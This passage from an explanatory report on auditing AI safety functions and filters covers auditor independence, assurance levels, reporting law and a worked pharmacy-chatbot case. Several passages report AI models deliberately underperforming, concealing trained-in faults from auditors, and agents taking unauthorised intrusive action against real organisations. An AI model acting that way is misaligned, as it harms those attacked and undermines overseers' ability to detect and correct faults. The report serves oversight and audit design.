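Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow further training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges gradually may be spread throughout it. Taylor and colleagues write that a password-locked model may recover its full performance more easily than one that underperforms because of its own goals.

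Hidden behaviour that was not deliberately trained may also be easier to find than the behaviour in these tests. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have caught it. A model that worked out the same strategy for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning. The hardest AuditBench models were also trained not to admit their behaviour, and a model with an accidental fault might not have had that training.

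Audits have found some faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's automated auditors found several unexpected behaviours in Claude 4, but their share of the total is unknown without a complete list of the model's faults. Other faults come to light outside audits. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

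For now, detection rates from planted faults are more useful for comparing audit methods than for estimating the chance that a particular model is safe. Planted faults can still help an auditor judge how much a clean result means. The auditor mixes altered models with the real one and doesn't tell the examiners which is which. If the examiners miss the faults in four of five altered models, the fact that they found nothing in the real one is little reassurance.

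## Who audits, with what access, and what happens to a finding

An auditor can miss a disabled safety function because they lack the skill to find it, because the company did not let them look, or because they had a reason not to find it.

| Auditor | What they can usually see | Main bias or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Settings, logs, code and staff across the company | The company pays their salaries |
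| Outside firm hired by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | They want the next contract |
| Regulator | Documents and staff that the law lets it demand | Few specialists, and pressure from industry |
| Uninvited researcher or journalist | What an ordinary account shows | No view of the settings, and a failure makes a better story than a pass |

Internal auditors report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides their possible work into audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as logging, monitoring and access controls) and of the company's decision-making. Checking whether a filter is on falls mostly into the second group. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about these systems to stay valid longer than findings about a model, because the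 controls change more slowly. A finding that a filter is on may not last as long, because an employee can change a setting in seconds even if the design of the controls changes slowly.

Companies don't know to treat uninvited testers differently, which gives these testers an advantage over everyone else. Their difficulty is often legal, because a realistic test may break the service's terms of use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want "safe harbors", rules that protect researchers who test in good faith.

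### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers check on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised how this worked at Boeing, but its report also gives reasons for the practice. The people who know a new aircraft best work for its maker, and the FAA has a limited staff. Aviation authorities worldwide delegate work this way, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death.

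That record shows that flying can be very safe even with extensive delegation. It is weak evidence about the 737 MAX, which entered service only in 2017 and whose two crashes are not in the US figures because they happened abroad.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated that to Boeing too.

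The FAA office that supervised Boeing oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives with 45 employees. Only 24 of those employees were engineers, which meant more than 60 representatives per engineer, and some of the engineers were new to the work. The Department of Transportation's inspector general had already found that the FAA's checks on such programmes often turned up paperwork errors instead of safety problems.

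In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision. The committee found several cases in which representatives knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the problem inside Boeing. Representatives had also agreed to play down MCAS and defer repairing the AOA Disagree alert.

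The FAA would not have been impartial even if it had done all the work itself. Its senior managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In a 2020 survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

Congress kept delegation but changed the terms in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each representative, and representatives may contact the agency directly. Managers who interfere with a representative's work risk a fine. The FAA had already stopped Boeing in 2019 from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them on alternate weeks, which lets the agency compare its own inspectors' results with Boeing's.

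### Who pays the auditor

AI developers currently choose and often pay their outside evaluators, under contracts that are mostly secret. An evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may not get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues compare this arrangement with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for clients tended to approve whatever the client presented. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay instead, but do not recommend any of them because there is so little evidence.

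The best evidence on auditor independence probably comes from an experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, published by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Several things changed at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than tests of an AI model.

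### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI developer deserves. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Evidence the company must provide | Methods this permits | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Connection to several model versions, with safety classifiers on or off; some documents; written statements | Private tests of dangerous abilities, short attempts to get round the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
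| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view of the model's internals; sample logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, looking for deliberate underperformance, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, weights and training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as managers make them | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
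| AAL-4, very high | Logs that reveal tampering; access to the hardware and buildings for several independent teams | Attestation, unannounced inspections, taking sample chips apart, rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new ways of cheating |

An AAL-1 audit takes weeks or a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs $1 million or more, and the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues call these estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. When they wrote, only AAL-1 was achievable. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began quickly.

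The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for detecting a disabled filter. An AAL-1 auditor can switch the classifiers on and off, but only on the connection the company provides. A service could therefore pass the audit even if its filter were off for every business customer in Japan. At AAL-2, the auditor must also confirm that the audited system is the one in use. Someone could still change a setting the next day, so Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to name the version and safety settings it covers and to expire when these change materially.

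Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. The levels are also designed for large developers, and a bank that rents a chatbot could check its own filter settings for far less than $300,000.

### How far inside an auditor should go

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue mainly, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, that no set of tests based only on a model's answers can cover every case, because the model's behaviour depends on where and how a company deploys it. An auditor who can examine the model's internal activity might find a dangerous ability or a planted trigger that those tests never activate.

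The results from planted faults only partly support this, since tools that required inside access brought little or no benefit in AuditBench. The case for access to settings, logs and deployment records is stronger, because an outsider often can't tell whether a filter is off or just works poorly.

Developers object that each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, which would be worse than the fault the auditor was looking for. Logs may contain users' private messages, export rules may bar foreign auditors from some material, and a firm that audits several rivals could carry ideas between them.

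These are reasons to control access, and other industries have found ways to do so. Auditors can work in the company's offices or on monitored laptops, and divide the material so that few people see all of it. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box access", which lets an auditor run any analysis on a model but not copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protected hardware for joint evaluations, though only on small systems not in public use.

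Controlled access can also weaken an audit, as it did when NASA's team had to rely on Toyota for answers about its code. Brundage and colleagues want the test environment to keep the audited company from watching the tests, and they want auditors to count it against the company if it refuses access without justification.

### When an audit makes things worse

A weak audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. Suppose ten chatbot operators have a disabled filter, and their business customers' own checks would catch six. If the customers stop checking because every operator now has a certificate, and the audits catch only three, seven faulty services stay in use instead of four.

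This is most likely where nobody has agreed what an audit must include. A company can choose a narrow question it is sure to pass, or make a claim so vague that no test could contradict it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist for frontier AI. They propose a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for US financial auditors. But strict standards could lock in immature methods, so Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests.

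An AI audit report should state at least what access the auditor had, which settings and routes they tested, who paid for the audit, and what the company refused to show.

### What the law requires

Most reporting duties apply only after harm or a crash, so an operator who discovers that a filter has been off for a year often does not have to tell any authority.

| Rule | What an organisation must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
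|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
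| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| NHTSA's standing order | Certain crashes within 30 seconds of using automated driving or advanced driver assistance | 5 days for serious crashes | In force, last amended in June 2025 |

The EU classes AI used in hiring and credit decisions as high-risk. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and operators must keep the logs for at least six months. Anthropic didn't find its January test incident until August, so a company that kept logs for the minimum period could have lost a similar record. The people who oversee a high-risk system must also be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that spring to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI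 built into products such as machinery.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are being tested for the first time. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' intrusions into other organisations' systems before making the incidents public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Regulators can now demand documents and interview employees. The Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

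Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such cases. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

Insiders and customers can also alert the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with AI providers and another for companies that build on another provider's model and suspect that provider of breaking the rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

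US law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) point out in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. California bars developers of frontier models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

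NHTSA's order does not cover ordinary automatic emergency braking, so a crash in a car whose emergency braking had been switched off need not appear in the reports. A separate rule requires carmakers to notify the agency within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, so they can delay the notice by postponing the determination.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. The car must record each time the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or has a severe failure. The authority that approves the car also audits the maker's safety management. In January 2026, UN experts approved a draft of a broader automated-driving regulation that would require monitoring and reporting after sale. It was not expected to take effect before 2027.

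### The FTC and false safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. An unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. The source expected formal demands for information and testimony from senior executives. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found a violation.

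Under US consumer law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company that advertises a filter that is off can deceive its customers even if it believes the filter is on. A practice can also be unfair without a false claim if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

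In 2024 the FTC applied the law to a safety product when it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons at school entrances. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC usually obtains this kind of order for a first deceptive claim, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

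### What to do with a finding

The FAA's 1995 note about Guam led nowhere because nobody had to act on it. An operator can avoid this by agreeing on a procedure before the audit starts:

1. Confirm the fault. Repeat the test from another account, find the setting or part responsible, and stop the automatic deletion of logs.
2. Estimate the exposure. Establish when the fault began, how many demands the function missed and whom this affected.
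3. Decide whether to stop the system, restore the function or substitute another protection. Someone who does not answer for the product's sales should make this decision.
4. Tell the users who may have been harmed or still face a risk, and any regulator with a claim to know.
5. Name a person responsible for the permanent repair and set a deadline, with a consequence if it passes.
6. Retest along the route that users take, and look for the same fault elsewhere.

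If the danger is severe, the operator should add a temporary protection before finishing the first two steps. Restoring the function is not always safest, because a safety function that acts wrongly can also do harm.

### A pharmacy's missing filter

Suppose a US pharmacy chain has a chatbot in its phone app that handles 20,000 conversations a day. The chain promises on its website that a filter blocks instructions for self-harm. On Monday 2 March 2026, an auditor finds that some test requests get past the filter in the app.

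To confirm the finding, the auditor sends 23 new probes from a second account, and ten get through. If the filter were on and stopped 95% of probes, at least ten would get through in fewer than one in ten million such tests. The change log shows that on 12 January an employee attached a setting to the app's requests that overrides the filter and was meant to last a day.

The filter used to block about 13 answers a day in the app, so over 49 days it probably missed about 640. The pharmacy deletes conversations after 30 days, so it can run only the last 30 days of them through the filter, which flags 410 answers. Pharmacists read these and judge 150 to be harmful, or five a day. In 12 of the conversations, the customer seems to have been in immediate danger. At the same rate, the 19 days of deleted records included about eight more such customers, whom the pharmacy can't identify.

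The other 260 flagged answers were harmless, and many concerned the maximum dose of a painkiller. The filter had been overridden because it blocked answers like these. Leaving it off would allow about five harmful answers a day. Closing the chatbot would send 20,000 conversations a day to a telephone line that can take 3,000. Restoring the filter takes ten minutes and would block about nine harmless answers a day. The pharmacy decides to restore it that morning and to offer everyone whose answer is blocked a call with a pharmacist, or about 14 calls a day.

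Pharmacists phone the 12 customers the same day, and the pharmacy writes to the others who received harmful answers. It also posts a notice in the app because it can't identify everyone affected. None of the reporting rules in the table applies, since the pharmacy doesn't develop the model and no car was involved. But the pharmacy's promise about the filter was false for seven weeks, so it publishes a correction and its lawyers consider approaching the FTC. It also tells the company that supplies the model.

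The head of digital services has until Friday 3 April to reduce the filter's unnecessary blocks without letting more harmful answers through. If she misses the deadline, the filter stays on and the pharmacists keep taking the calls.

To retest the filter, the auditor sends another 23 probes through the app, and one gets through. If the filter were still off and the model alone refused 60% of probes, at most one probe would get through in only about one in 8,000 such tests. The auditor also sends 50 ordinary questions about doses to measure how often the filter wrongly blocks them, before anyone adjusts it. A search for the same override finds it on tablets in 30 shops, so the pharmacy has to restore the filter there and estimate the exposure again.

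The pharmacy then adds an alert for any day when the app's filter blocks nothing. The filter makes about 13 blocks on a normal day, so this alert would have revealed the override by the end of 13 January.
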